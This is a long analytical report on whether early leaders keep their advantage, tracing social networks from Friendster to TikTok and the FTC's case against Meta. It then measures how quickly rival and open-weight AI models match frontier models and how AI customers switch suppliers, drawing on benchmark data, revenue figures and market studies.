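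By this measure, Friendster was sturdier than LiveJournal, a blogging site, and Facebook, both of which were more successful. Those two sites would each lose 80 percent of their users once people needed about ten friends to stay, while Friendster would lose that share only once they needed more than 60. Garcia and colleagues conclude that network structure alone cannot explain Friendster's failure, and they point to bad design decisions. The comparison with Facebook is shaky because it relies on a sample of about three million users, and the sampling method may have made them look less connected than they were.

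Friendster kept adding accounts, but a growing share of its new members connected only to the fringe of the network and had little reason to stay. That share was already unusually large shortly after the site reached 22 million accounts, around the time its popularity in America faded. It passed one half before the site reached 80 million.

In 2009 Friendster changed its interface and had technical problems while Facebook was growing quickly. Garcia and colleagues simulated Friendster's decline by assuming that the number of friends users needed to stay then rose by about six a month. In the simulation, the site shrank from 58 million active users to 10 million by June 2010, which closely matched the fall in Google searches for Friendster.

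The match is less impressive than it looks because the researchers had no record of who was active. They estimated this from the searches, and they set the monthly increase to fit the start and end of the period. They also did not observe whether people left because their friends had left. But their explanation is plausible, and it describes a danger that Arthur's model leaves out. Once people start to leave, network effects can speed up a leader's decline.

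### Why Facebook could overtake a larger network

Most people care much more about whether their friends use a network than about its total size. The encyclopedia entry *Path Dependence* describes something similar in railways, where a track gauge is more valuable to a railway if connecting lines use it too.

Mark Zuckerberg opened Facebook to Harvard students in February 2004, then to other universities, and to the general public in 2006. Suppose a student in Facebook's early days has 100 friends, most of them on campus. If 15 of them are among MySpace's 20 million members and 60 are among Facebook's 5,000, Facebook is the larger network for her. More than half of Harvard's undergraduates joined in the first month. Although Facebook was a follower nationally, it could repeat this growth one campus at a time and become the early leader at individual universities without ever having to match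 MySpace's total membership.

Multihoming, or using competing services at the same time, made the move easier. Both sites were free, so a student could try Facebook and keep a MySpace page, much as people can now use several AI models side by side. Friends could check both sites for a while and gradually stop opening one, without having to agree on a day to move.

Facebook could also recruit many people who had never settled on a social network. Even if it had won over all of MySpace's 115 million monthly visitors from early 2008, more than 700 million of its users at the end of 2011 would have come from elsewhere. New users also arrive in Arthur's model, but they all see the same leader. A new user in 2009 whose classmates or relatives were on Facebook had no reason to care that MySpace had once been bigger.

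Product quality also mattered, though it is hard to say how much. Friendster's slow pages gave people a reason to try other sites. MySpace's pages were cluttered, and its advertising deal with Google rewarded it for traffic, which gave it little reason to simplify them.

### Google+ had distribution but few conversations

Google+ had far better distribution than Facebook had started with. Google opened it in June 2011, promoted it on the search page and linked it to Gmail. In 2013 it began requiring people to use Google+ to comment on YouTube videos. That October, Google reported 540 million monthly users of Google+ features across its websites.

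Few Google+ users spent much time on the network itself. In January 2012, visitors averaged about three minutes on Google+ and seven and a half hours on Facebook, according to the research firm comScore. In 2018, Google said that 90 percent of visits lasted less than five seconds. Google had also found security flaws, and it closed the consumer version in April 2019.

Microsoft had used its control of Windows to win the browser market, but a browser is useful as soon as it is installed. Google could create Google+ accounts for people but could not make them post, and an account was of little use until friends did. Multihoming was as easy as it had been when Facebook was the follower, so it cannot be enough on its own to let a follower win. By 2011 most people's friends were already on Facebook, and Google+ was similar enough that it gave groups of friends little reason to move. Its failure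 is good evidence that network effects protect a leader from a close copy.

### TikTok and the case against Meta

TikTok arrived in the United States in 2018 and competed with Facebook without rebuilding people's networks of friends. People spend more than 70 percent of their time on the app in its main feed, which selects videos by predicting what each viewer will like. A new user can enjoy it on the first day without knowing anybody. TikTok still has a network effect, because a large audience attracts video creators, but creators often post the same videos on several apps.

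Facebook's network had also lost some of its value. Many people's friend lists had filled up with acquaintances they no longer cared about, and group chats had become a more appealing way to talk to close friends. By January 2025, Americans spent only 17 percent of their time on Facebook and 7 percent of their time on Instagram looking at friends' posts. Meta, as the company that owns both is now called, had become a follower itself. It copied TikTok's short videos with Reels, which it added to Instagram in 2020 and Facebook in 2021.

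These figures come from a lawsuit that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) brought in 2020. The FTC argued that Facebook's purchases of Instagram in 2012 and the messaging service WhatsApp in 2014 were meant to protect a monopoly in "personal social networking", a market that left out TikTok and YouTube.

Judge James Boasberg had unusually good evidence on whether people treated other apps as substitutes for Facebook and Instagram. The economist John List, a witness for Meta, recruited 6,000 people and paid some of them $4 for each hour they cut from their use of Facebook or Instagram. Those who cut back on Facebook moved more of that time to YouTube than to TikTok. But TikTok gained more relative to how much people already used each app. Its share of the freed time was 2.7 times its usual share, compared with 2.1 times for YouTube.

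India's 2020 ban on TikTok provided evidence over a longer period. Nine months later, time spent on Facebook had risen by over 60 percent in India but had not changed in List's comparison group, a weighted average of similar countries. Time on Instagram had risen by 150 percent in India and about 25 percent in the comparison group.

People mostly kept their accounts but divided their time differently. Facebook still had 240 million active users in the United States, and about 170 million Americans used TikTok each month. Counting members would have hidden much of what Meta had lost, so Boasberg relied mainly on time spent. When he included TikTok and YouTube in the market, Meta's share was around 30 percent. Without YouTube, the FTC's own expert estimated the share at 54 percent, down from an estimated 58 percent in 2022. On November 18, 2025, Boasberg ruled that Meta did not have a monopoly.

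The FTC had to show that Meta was breaking the law now or was about to, so the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia did not decide whether Facebook had been a monopoly when it bought Instagram. The ruling is therefore weak evidence about how safe Facebook was from competitors in its first decade. Instagram might have become a serious rival if Facebook had not bought it.

The FTC said on January 20, 2026 that it would appeal (Associated Press, 2026). FTC officials maintain that Meta kept its position by buying its most significant competitors. Meta answered in August that friends' posts now make up less than 15 percent of what people see in Facebook's feed (MediaPost, *Meta Fights FTC Bid To Revive Monopoly Charges*, 2026). In October the agency was still asking the appeals court to revive the case (MediaPost, *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta*, 2026).

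## How quickly leads in AI capability are matched

Google+ failed largely because people's friends were already on Facebook. A company trying to match a rival's AI model doesn't face this problem, because how well a model solves an equation doesn't depend on how many people use it. OpenAI's closest rivals took about a year to match GPT-4, which came out in March 2023. By late 2026, the best model that anyone could download was between two and seven months behind the best closed models, which customers can use only through a service the developer controls. The range is wide because researchers measure the gap in different ways.

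### Starting and stopping the clock

Researchers usually measure catch-up time with a benchmark, a standard set of tasks used to score many models. They count the time between the first model reaching a given score and a rival's model reaching the same score.

OpenAI released o1-preview, the first prominent reasoning model, on September 12, 2024. Reasoning models work through a problem step by step before answering. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight reasoning model, on January 20, 2025. On several benchmarks, R1 passed scores that o1-preview had been the first to reach, so the catch-up time was 130 days.

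The gap between a leader and a follower can be measured backward, as the time since the leader was where the follower is now, or forward, as the time the follower will need to reach the leader's current level. The backward-looking gap in January 2025 was 4.3 months. The forward-looking gap in September 2024 was also 4.3 months, but nobody could know that until R1 appeared. Most published figures are backward-looking for this reason, so they leave out the leader's newest advances, which followers have not yet matched.

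In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous writer scaling01 (2026) estimated in two ways how far Chinese models trail US ones. The first estimate used Kimi K3, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot announced on July 16, 2026. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which the research group Epoch AI builds from dozens of benchmarks, Kimi K3 scored between two OpenAI models released on February 5 and March 5, a backward-looking gap of 4.4 to 5.3 months. But Anthropic had announced a much stronger model, Mythos Preview, in April. Extending recent trends, scaling01 forecast that Chinese models would match it in March 2027, 11 months after its announcement. Extending the trend for Moonshot alone, or for its Chinese rival Z.ai, gave a date of late December 2026.

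Moonshot may have matched Mythos Preview sooner than forecast. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses a different index, from the firm Artificial Analysis. On that index, Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights were released on November 4, outscored Claude Fable 5, which scaling01 considers about as capable as Mythos Preview. That would make the catch-up time seven months. But Kimi K3 also did better on Artificial Analysis's indexes than on Epoch's, so the forecast could still prove right on Epoch's scale, for which it was made.

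### Why estimates for open models disagree

*Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) divides the history of large language models into three eras and measures how long open models took to match the first closed model of each era.

| Era | Closed model | Open model that matched it | Months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early scaling | GPT-3.5, November 2022 | Llama 3.1 405B, July 2024 | 19.7 |
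| Reasoning | o1-preview, September 2024 | Updated DeepSeek R1, May 2025 | 8.5 |
| Agents | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Kimi K2.6, April 2026 | 4.8 |

The researchers conclude that catch-up time halves with each era. Three measurements are weak support for that claim, and the result depends on which closed model they measure from. Open models roughly matched GPT-4o, the last leading closed model of the first era, in about seven and a half months. If the researchers had measured from GPT-4o instead of GPT-3.5, they would have found almost no change between the first two eras. In the third era, GPT-5.2 came out 17 days after Opus 4.5 and did better on the same tests, and open models took six months to match it.

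The reasoning era also starts with o1-preview, the model in the worked example above, but here the measured lag is 8.5 months instead of 4.3. The original R1 matched o1-preview on some benchmarks, but its average on the tests that Cloutier and colleagues chose was 12 points lower. R1 closed that gap only with its May update.

Other data, from 17 benchmarks, suggest that the gap was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has widened since. By the spring of 2026, open models were roughly four to six months behind on benchmarks with public questions and eight to ten months behind on benchmarks with private ones.

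Several others measured the gap in 2026. Lambert (2026) saw it holding steady in *Open models in perpetual catch-up*. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) tested DeepSeek's V4 Pro. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models' hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, and Barry compared the same kind of skills for Epoch AI in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

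| Estimate | What it covers | How far open models were behind |
|---|---|---|
| Lambert, February | General ability | About 6 months |
| CAISI, May | DeepSeek V4 Pro in five subjects | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May | General ability | 4 months on average since January |
| AISI, July | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry, October | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka, December | General ability | 3 months |

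The choice of benchmark explains much of the disagreement. V4 Pro performed about as well as American models released two months earlier on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but about as well as GPT-5, released eight months earlier, on CAISI's benchmarks. V4 Pro solved 97 percent of the problems in one mathematics contest, compared with 100 percent for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. On a private test of rewriting programs in another programming language, it scored 44 percent, compared with 78 percent for GPT-5.5.

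A gap measured in months can also mean a large difference in ability. On CAISI's scale, every 200 points triples the odds that a model will solve a given task, and GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. If V4 Pro had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would have about a 93 percent chance.

Private tests probably show larger gaps because developers cannot practise for them as easily. A developer can build thousands of training tasks that closely resemble a public benchmark, and its model's score will rise by more than its usefulness. Cloutier and colleagues still preferred Claude Fable 5 for daily work, although Kimi K3 may have scored higher on their own tests. Private tests can also exaggerate the gap, because testers often protect their questions by running Chinese models through outside hosting companies, where a faulty setup can lower a model's score.

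Estimates of how far a model trails can differ even between indexes from the same company. scaling01 calculated that Kimi K3 was about six weeks behind on Artificial Analysis's main index. It was 95 days behind on the company's Progress Index, which Raschka used because it puts old and new models on a common scale. More than half of the main index's weight goes to agent tasks and short programming problems, which are among Kimi's strongest areas.

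The size of the gap also depends on which dates are used. Raschka counts to the day a model's weights become public, which for Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days after a closed model first reached its score. According to *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026), Moonshot had been selling access to the model since October 23, and counting to that date makes the gap 52 days. A backward-looking gap grows by a day every day until a better open model arrives, so by December 3 it had reached 93 days. In *Prediction*, Jamie Dborin, who founded the AI company Doubleword, had used a chart of how the gap had changed over time to predict that an open model would reach the frontier on that day.

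Finally, the clocks run on public releases, and developers often have better models that they have not released. GPT-4 finished training 218 days before it came out. To find the gap between what two developers can actually build, one would need to know how long each holds its models back:

true gap = measured gap + leader's delay − follower's delay

If two companies release comparable models three months apart, but the leader waited four months before release and the follower waited one, the true gap is six months. scaling01 suspects that American companies were holding back their most capable models in the summer of 2026, partly because of legal uncertainty about releasing models with dangerous skills. American companies also seem to do more safety testing than Chinese ones, which lengthens their delay before release.

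Followers have gained some hacking abilities faster than the overall gap would suggest. Mythos Preview was the first model that could build sophisticated, complete software attacks without help. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that Z.ai's open-weight GLM-5.3 could do the same about five months later, but Barry puts that model six to seven months behind in hacking as a whole. AISI found a gap of four months on short hacking tasks and nearly seven on long simulated attacks, one of which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Through most of 2025, it had measured a gap of six to ten months.

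A gap of three to eight months fits most of these estimates. The evidence that the gap is steadily shrinking is weak, since results from private tests suggest the opposite.

### How long OpenAI's closed rivals took

The same method works for companies that keep their models closed. The next table shows how long after the release of an OpenAI model each rival first released a model that scored at least as high. The scores and dates come from Epoch AI's data of October 2025 and May 2026.

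| OpenAI's model | Anthropic | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, March 2023 | 12 months (Claude 3 Opus) | 11 months (Gemini 1.5 Pro) | 16 months (Llama 3.1 405B) |
| o1-preview, September 2024 | 5 months (Claude 3.7 Sonnet) | 6 months (Gemini 2.5 Pro) | 19 months (Muse Spark) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | 6 months (Claude Opus 4.6) | 3 months (Gemini 3 Pro) | 8 months (Muse Spark) |

Some of these figures depend on small differences. Claude Opus 4.5 came out less than four months after GPT-5 and scored 149.89 to GPT-5's 150. Anthropic is therefore not counted as having caught up until its next model, even though the margin of error is several points. Google's lag would be 14 months instead of 11 if it were measured to the version of Gemini 1.5 Pro that Epoch scored, which came out in May 2024.

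OpenAI's lead had become very small by the end of 2025. Between November and early March, the top score passed from OpenAI to Google and back twice, mostly by margins too small to mean much. In November 2026, Anthropic held the record with Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 174, according to Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*.

xAI, which Elon Musk founded in 2023, started later and caught up quickly. Grok-2 passed GPT-4's score 17 months after GPT-4 came out. Grok 3 needed five months to pass o1-preview, and Grok 4 passed o3, a later OpenAI reasoning model, in less than three. The company did this largely by buying computing power. In 2024 it set up a data centre in Memphis with 100,000 Nvidia chips in about four months. Epoch AI's admittedly speculative estimates imply that xAI used more than seven times as much computing to train Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5, which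 came out a month later and scored higher.

Meta's record shows that money is not enough to keep up with the best models. Its Llama 3.1 405B was only 71 days behind the best closed model in July 2024, by Raschka's measure. But Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, scored lower than o1-preview, then seven months old, and Meta released nothing better for a year. Meta had plenty of chips during this period. According to Nathan Lambert's notes on the podcast site PodRocket, Epoch AI estimated that Meta and OpenAI each had about 11 percent of the world's AI computing power and Anthropic had 6 percent.

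In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49 percent of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put its founder, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory. Meta also hired researchers from OpenAI and other rivals. Its next major model, Muse Spark, was released in April 2026 and matched a score that Anthropic and OpenAI had first reached two months earlier. A company with enough money and people can apparently cut its lag from about 19 months to two months with one release.

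### How the knowledge reaches rivals

Google itself gave its rivals the most important idea when eight people working there published a paper in June 2017 on the transformer, the neural network design behind ChatGPT. Earlier language models mostly processed a passage one word at a time. A transformer calculates how relevant each word is to the others and processes them all together, so developers can spread its training over many chips. OpenAI released its first GPT, which used this design, a year later. All eight had left Google by August 2023, several of them to start AI companies.

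Leading developers now publish far less about their methods, but rivals still learn a lot because researchers change jobs and talk to friends at other companies. Anthropic's founders, for example, came from OpenAI. Chinese developers also share more with one another than American ones do, and Lambert thinks this helps new methods spread quickly among them.

Rivals can also reconstruct a method once they know it works, as Apple's engineers did after visiting Xerox PARC. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Working from little public information, a small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months of its release. Several companies produced reasoning models within months of o1's release, some with much less computing power.

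A follower can distil any model the leader sells by sending it many questions and training its own model on the answers. Epoch AI compares DeepSeek's R1 with smaller models that the company trained on R1's outputs. R1 solved 79.8 percent of the problems in a difficult school mathematics contest, while a distilled model with 32 billion parameters solved 72.6 percent and one with 1.5 billion solved 28.9 percent.

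In 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling from Claude. According to Epoch AI, MiniMax may have obtained 100 billion tokens (word fragments) from Claude, while distilling R1 can take as few as 4 billion. OpenAI had made a similar complaint about DeepSeek in early 2025, and Google has long complained about the practice, according to Fast Company Middle East.

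Even if the accusations are true, it is unclear how much distillation has helped. A quick follow-up is not good evidence of distillation. Z.ai released GLM-5 within a week of a new Claude Opus, and nobody suggested that GLM-5 had been distilled from that model. Training alone may take three months, so a model that matches a rival within one or two months was probably well under way before the rival's model came out. Its developer could still have distilled from earlier models, or used the rival's new model to refine its own in the last weeks.

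Rivals can train their own models on the answers that an AI company sells, a technique called distillation. Epoch AI guesses that distillation lets a follower manage with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. A distilled model may do well only on the skills that its developer chose to copy. Lambert thinks distillation matters less now that developers rely more on reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error. The leader can also keep its best model away from most customers, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview because of the model's hacking skills, but then it gives up sales.

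### From the "no moat" memo to cheap followers

In the spring of 2023, a Google engineer argued in a memo that soon leaked, "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI". The weights of Meta's first Llama model had leaked a few weeks earlier, and hobbyists were quickly improving it. The engineer thought the hobbyists were doing for $100 what Google struggled to do for $10 million.

The memo was much too early. A ChinaTalk discussion from some time after November 2023 included the view that no open model came close to GPT-4 and that the gap was widening. Llama 3.1 405B closed the gap in July 2024, but Epoch AI estimates that Meta used almost twice as much computing power to train it as OpenAI had used for GPT-4.

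Costs fell after that. DeepSeek-V3 came out five months after Llama 3.1 405B and scored higher than both it and GPT-4, with about a sixth of the computing GPT-4 had needed. Such savings come partly from better chips and partly from better training methods. Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) estimate in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that together these make each dollar spent on training about 3.9 times as effective every year. At that rate, a model that costs $100 million to train today would cost about $26 million in a year and $6.5 million in two.

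Followers' models can also be cheaper to use than the leader's. On hacking tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 both always solved, AISI paid $15.17 per task for Opus 4.6 and an estimated $6.12 for GLM-5.2, a similarly skilled open model released four months later. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a model that runs on a home computer's graphics chip can be a year or less behind the frontier.

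### Do diminishing returns bring models together?

A leader benefits from falling costs too, because it can put its much larger budget into the same improved chips and methods. Gundlach and colleagues argue that small developers will nevertheless end up with models nearly as good as the leader's, because each increase in computing power buys less improvement than the last. They start from a standard formula for a model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next token of text:

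loss = 1.7 + 1070 × C^(−0.155)

C is the amount of computing used in training, adjusted for better methods, and 1.7 is a floor that no model can get below. Suppose two developers each begin with a budget of $1,000. One spends $1,000 on every new model, while the other increases its budget 3.57-fold each year, roughly as the largest companies did between 2010 and 2022. Both benefit equally from better chips and methods. The formula then gives these results:

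| Years later | Leader's budget | Difference in loss | Small developer's lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $45,500 | 0.20 | 1.4 years |
| 10 | $336 million | 0.09 | 4.8 years |
| 15 | $195 billion | 0.03 | 7.2 years |

The leader's advantage in performance peaks after a little over three years and then shrinks, although its budget keeps growing. But the last column shows that its lead in time grows. After ten years, the small developer's new model is only as good as one the leader built nearly five years earlier. So even if Gundlach and colleagues are right, followers are not necessarily catching up any faster.

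A small difference in loss can matter more on tasks with many steps. If one model gets each step right 98 percent of the time and another 95 percent, the first completes a 20-step job 67 percent of the time and the second 36 percent. Gundlach and colleagues account for this effect and find that the leader keeps its advantage longer on tasks with more steps.

Their evidence from actual models is mixed. Among models that cost between 50 cents and $1 per million tokens to use, the best have moved much closer to the best models at any price. When they compare models by size instead, as a rough stand-in for training cost, the gap seems to be constant or growing. They also admit that the argument may not hold for reinforcement learning or for training on data that models generate themselves. The formula describes how well a model imitates human text, which can teach it only a limited amount, and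 a model that learns by trial and error can go beyond that limit.

Lambert was surprised that open models had stayed so close to those of the big American companies, which had far more money, chips and data, and wondered whether diminishing returns were the reason.

### Computing power and export controls

The main argument against convergence is that followers cannot get enough computing power to stay close. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, and Epoch AI doubts that Chinese and open developers can make up such a difference by being clever. Leaders can also copy followers' ideas, especially when followers publish their models, and can pay more for talented people. MiniMax and Z.ai still use much more computing power on experiments than on training their finished models, which suggests that they have to work out a lot for themselves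 rather than copy it.

American export controls restrict sales of advanced chips to China. About 72 percent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 percent to China, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Epoch AI's data show Chinese models trailing American ones by four to 14 months since 2023, with an average of seven. Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, has said the gap may actually be widening.

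In April 2026 Epoch AI thought the gap was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, and might grow if the leaders' models sped up their research. It was less sure about the longer term, because Chinese companies can rent computing power abroad, smuggle chips or eventually buy better ones made in China.

Access to chips does not fully explain these lags, though. Amazon faces no export controls and has far more computing power than Moonshot, but Raschka found that Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model in December 2026, was 177 days behind the closed frontier. That was almost twice as far behind as Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

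## Whether AI customers stay with the first supplier

Rivals took about a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4 but much longer to match the company's sales. Anthropic launched its assistant, Claude, in March 2023 but did not overtake OpenAI in revenue until the second quarter of 2026. ChatGPT still has far more users than any other AI assistant.

### How Anthropic overtook OpenAI

| Revenue, in billions of dollars | OpenAI | Anthropic |
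|---|---|---|
| 2023 | About 2 (annualised) | 0.04 |
| 2024 | 3.7 | 0.39 |
| 2025 | 13.1 | 4.6 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 5.7 | 4.7 |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 6.7 | 11.6 |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 10 | 17 |

Anthropic's figures come from its filings for a stock market listing, as summarised in Rijo's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue* (2026) and Nolan's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). OpenAI does not publish accounts, so its figures come from leaks and briefings to investors. The 2024 and 2025 figures are from Garfinkle's *OpenAI's balance sheet remains the most mysterious—and consequential—in business* (2026). The 2026 figures are from SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI falls further behind Anthropic, with disappointing revenue growth and mounting losses* (2026) and The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026).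 The 2023 figure, from PYMNTS's *OpenAI's Annual Recurring Revenue Tripled to $20 Billion in 2025*, is annualised, meaning it projects recent sales over a full year. OpenAI was growing quickly, so it probably earned less than that in 2023.

Anthropic and OpenAI also count some sales differently. Suppose a customer pays $100 for an AI model through a cloud company such as Amazon or Microsoft. Anthropic records the full $100 as revenue and the cloud company's cut as an expense, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained* (2026). OpenAI records only the part it receives, about $20 according to Albergotti's *Anthropic is gaining on OpenAI's revenue, but hasn't yet eclipsed it* (2026). Accountants can defend either method, depending on whether they think the AI company or the cloud company is responsible for delivering the product.

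This difference raises Anthropic's figure relative to OpenAI's, but it is too small to explain the gap. A person familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that counting only its own share would lower its revenue by 6 to 10 percent. That would put its third-quarter revenue at $15.3 billion to $15.9 billion, still more than one and a half times OpenAI's. In April 2026, by Albergotti's account, Anthropic's method would have added up to $8 billion a year to OpenAI's revenue, or $2 billion a quarter. That would bring OpenAI's second-quarter revenue to as much as $8.7 billion, compared with Anthropic's $11.6 billion.

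The method matters more for dating the change precisely. In April, Anthropic announced annualised revenue of $30 billion, while OpenAI reported $2 billion a month, or $24 billion a year. SaaStr's *Anthropic Just Passed OpenAI in Revenue* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was ahead, but the extra $8 billion would have kept OpenAI slightly in front. Epoch AI had projected from earlier trends that the two companies' revenues would cross in August.

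Annualised figures also need some caution. *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in October OpenAI put its annualised revenue at about $50 billion, $20 billion less than it had told investors a month earlier.

### New spending decided it

Anthropic could overtake OpenAI without taking its existing customers. Together, the two companies earned $4.4 billion in an average quarter of 2025 and $27 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Even if every customer had kept spending the same amount with the same company, more than 80 percent of that $27 billion would have been new money. Anthropic won about 70 percent of the increase. Facebook had overtaken MySpace in a similar way.

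Much of the new money went to coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision. Josh You and Lynette Bye (2026), in *An update on AI's most important number*, suggest that these agents became good enough for widespread use around the release of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. OpenAI had been early in this market too, with a model that powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot in 2021. But Anthropic became the early leader in coding agents because it had the more successful product when demand rose sharply.

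Anthropic's position may not last either. Its revenue growth slowed from 144 percent in the second quarter to 47 percent in the third, while OpenAI's rose from 18 percent to nearly 50 percent after it released new models and cut prices. In its filing, Anthropic attributes a loss of about $600 million in revenue between the two quarters to discounts and cheaper new models, according to Nolan.

Anthropic's lead looks larger in one widely quoted estimate of business spending. *The Anthropic IPO turned AI into a two-horse race* (Pejic, 2026) cites a Menlo Ventures report that gives Anthropic 55 percent of what companies spend on connecting their own software to AI models, nearly double OpenAI's share. Menlo, a venture capital firm, invests in Anthropic, so it benefits if people believe the company is winning. The estimate also leaves out much of Google's AI business, because Google sells AI as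 part of its office software and cloud services.

Anthropic, which has more revenue than OpenAI, is also much closer to making a profit. According to Landymore, OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter was more than $10.9 billion, and Anthropic's was $567 million. OpenAI serves hundreds of millions of people who pay nothing, which is expensive but may protect its position with consumers.

### ChatGPT and Gemini

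In 2026, ChatGPT's share of monthly AI assistant users fell below half for the first time. It was 46.4 percent at the end of May, according to The Nation Thailand's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% for first time* (2026), citing data from the research firm Sensor Tower. Google's Gemini had 27.7 percent and Claude had 10.3 percent in the same data, according to Tech Digest's *ChatGPT market share falls below 50% as AI competition intensifies* (2026).

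ChatGPT was nevertheless growing, and had more than 1.1 billion monthly users. A company can lose market share without losing users when people multihome, or use competing services at the same time. If 100 people use only ChatGPT and then all start using Gemini as well, ChatGPT's share of user accounts falls from 100 to 50 percent.

Website visits show the same pattern. Over about a year, monthly visits to ChatGPT rose from 3.8 billion to 5.7 billion, while visits to Gemini rose from 267 million to around 2 billion, according to Il Sole 24 Ore. ChatGPT went from 14 times as many visits as Gemini to just under three times as many.

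Google has several advantages over OpenAI. It can offer Gemini to people who already use its search engine or an Android phone. It also designs its own AI chips, called TPUs, and runs its own data centres, which should make free users cheaper to serve. It already has one of the world's largest advertising businesses, whereas OpenAI began showing advertisements in ChatGPT only in February 2026.

Distribution like Gemini's was not enough for Google+, but it should help Gemini more because an AI assistant is useful whether or not a person's friends use it. In this respect Gemini is closer to Internet Explorer, which distribution helped against Netscape. But it is hard to say how much of Gemini's growth came from distribution, because Google's models were improving at the same time.

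Consumers can leave an AI supplier quickly. In March 2026, after OpenAI signed an agreement with the US Department of War and Anthropic declined to work with the department, Americans uninstalled ChatGPT at about three times the usual rate for a week, according to Sensor Tower's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Claude had more daily downloads than ChatGPT from March 1 to 5. ChatGPT then regained the lead in downloads, but by a much smaller margin than before. Claude's share of American users rose from 4.4 percent to nearly 14 percent in the year to May.

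A large number of users brings in little money if most of them pay nothing. Claude earns far more per user than its share of users would suggest. But the marketing scholar Daniel McCarthy, interviewed by the University of Maryland's Robert H. Smith School of Business (2026), thinks Anthropic has less room to raise its revenue per user because it already charges so much.

### What customers do when a new model appears

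The economist Andrey Fradkin studied switching between models in *Demand for LLMs* (2025), using data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that sells access to models from many developers through one account. A programmer using OpenRouter can often change models by editing one line of code.

Fradkin found that new models gained users quickly and that their usage levelled off within weeks. Some mainly replaced older models. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for example, took much of its usage from its predecessor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Other new models seemed to attract new demand without taking much from existing ones. Many apps also used several models at once.

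Fradkin concludes that AI models differ enough for their developers to keep some customers and some control over prices. If models were interchangeable, customers would presumably move to whichever was cheapest or newest. With different models, an app might send simple questions to a cheap one and difficult programming tasks to an expensive one, so a better programming model would give it a reason to switch only the programming tasks.

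In *State of AI* (2025), OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz used a much larger dataset from the marketplace. They grouped each model's users by the month they started and measured how many were still using it later. Most groups shrank quickly, but users in some of the earliest groups stayed much longer. About 40 percent of those who started using Claude 4 Sonnet in May 2025 or Gemini 2.5 Pro that June were still using the same model five months later.

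The researchers explain this by comparing a model to Cinderella's slipper. Some users have a task that no existing model can do well enough. When a new model can, they build their work around it and have little reason to look further. Schmalensee's buyers similarly stayed with the first stain remover that worked. If this explanation is right, a developer gains a first-mover advantage each time its model is the first to handle a valuable task, even if other companies were selling models long before.

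However, people who try a model in its first month may be more serious users than those who come later, and would stay longer with any model that suited them. Even in these loyal groups, about 60 percent had stopped using the model after five months, although some may have moved to a newer one from the same developer.

OpenRouter's customers are also unusual, since they chose a service that makes switching easy. Larger businesses seem to switch less. In a survey Menlo published in mid-2025, 11 percent of those building products with AI had changed supplier in the previous year, while 66 percent had moved to a newer model from the same supplier. Most customers therefore stayed with their supplier while the market leader was losing share, which is possible because there was so much new spending.

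### What makes leaving harder

An assistant that remembers earlier conversations becomes more useful over time. Someone who has spent a year telling ChatGPT about their health, job and writing style would have to explain it all again to a new assistant. This is a weaker barrier to switching than having friends on a social network, because the user can ask the old assistant to list what it remembers and paste the answer into the new one. The list may leave out some of what the old assistant has learned, and many people will not bother to transfer it.

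Programmers build up a different kind of investment. Anthropic's Claude Code can read a company's whole codebase, change files and run tests. Sacra describes how customers can add "skills", which are packages of reusable instructions and scripts, and connect it to outside data and tools. A team that has written dozens of skills and learned how Claude Code tends to fail would lose some of that work by switching suppliers. But the instructions are mostly in ordinary language, so another company's model can often follow them, and a coding agent can help rewrite the rest.

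Large companies probably face the highest switching costs. Before using an AI system widely, a company may have to check its security, negotiate a contract, give it access to internal records and train staff. If the company later changes models, it has to retest every automated task, because a model that is better on average can still make new mistakes in a task such as processing invoices.

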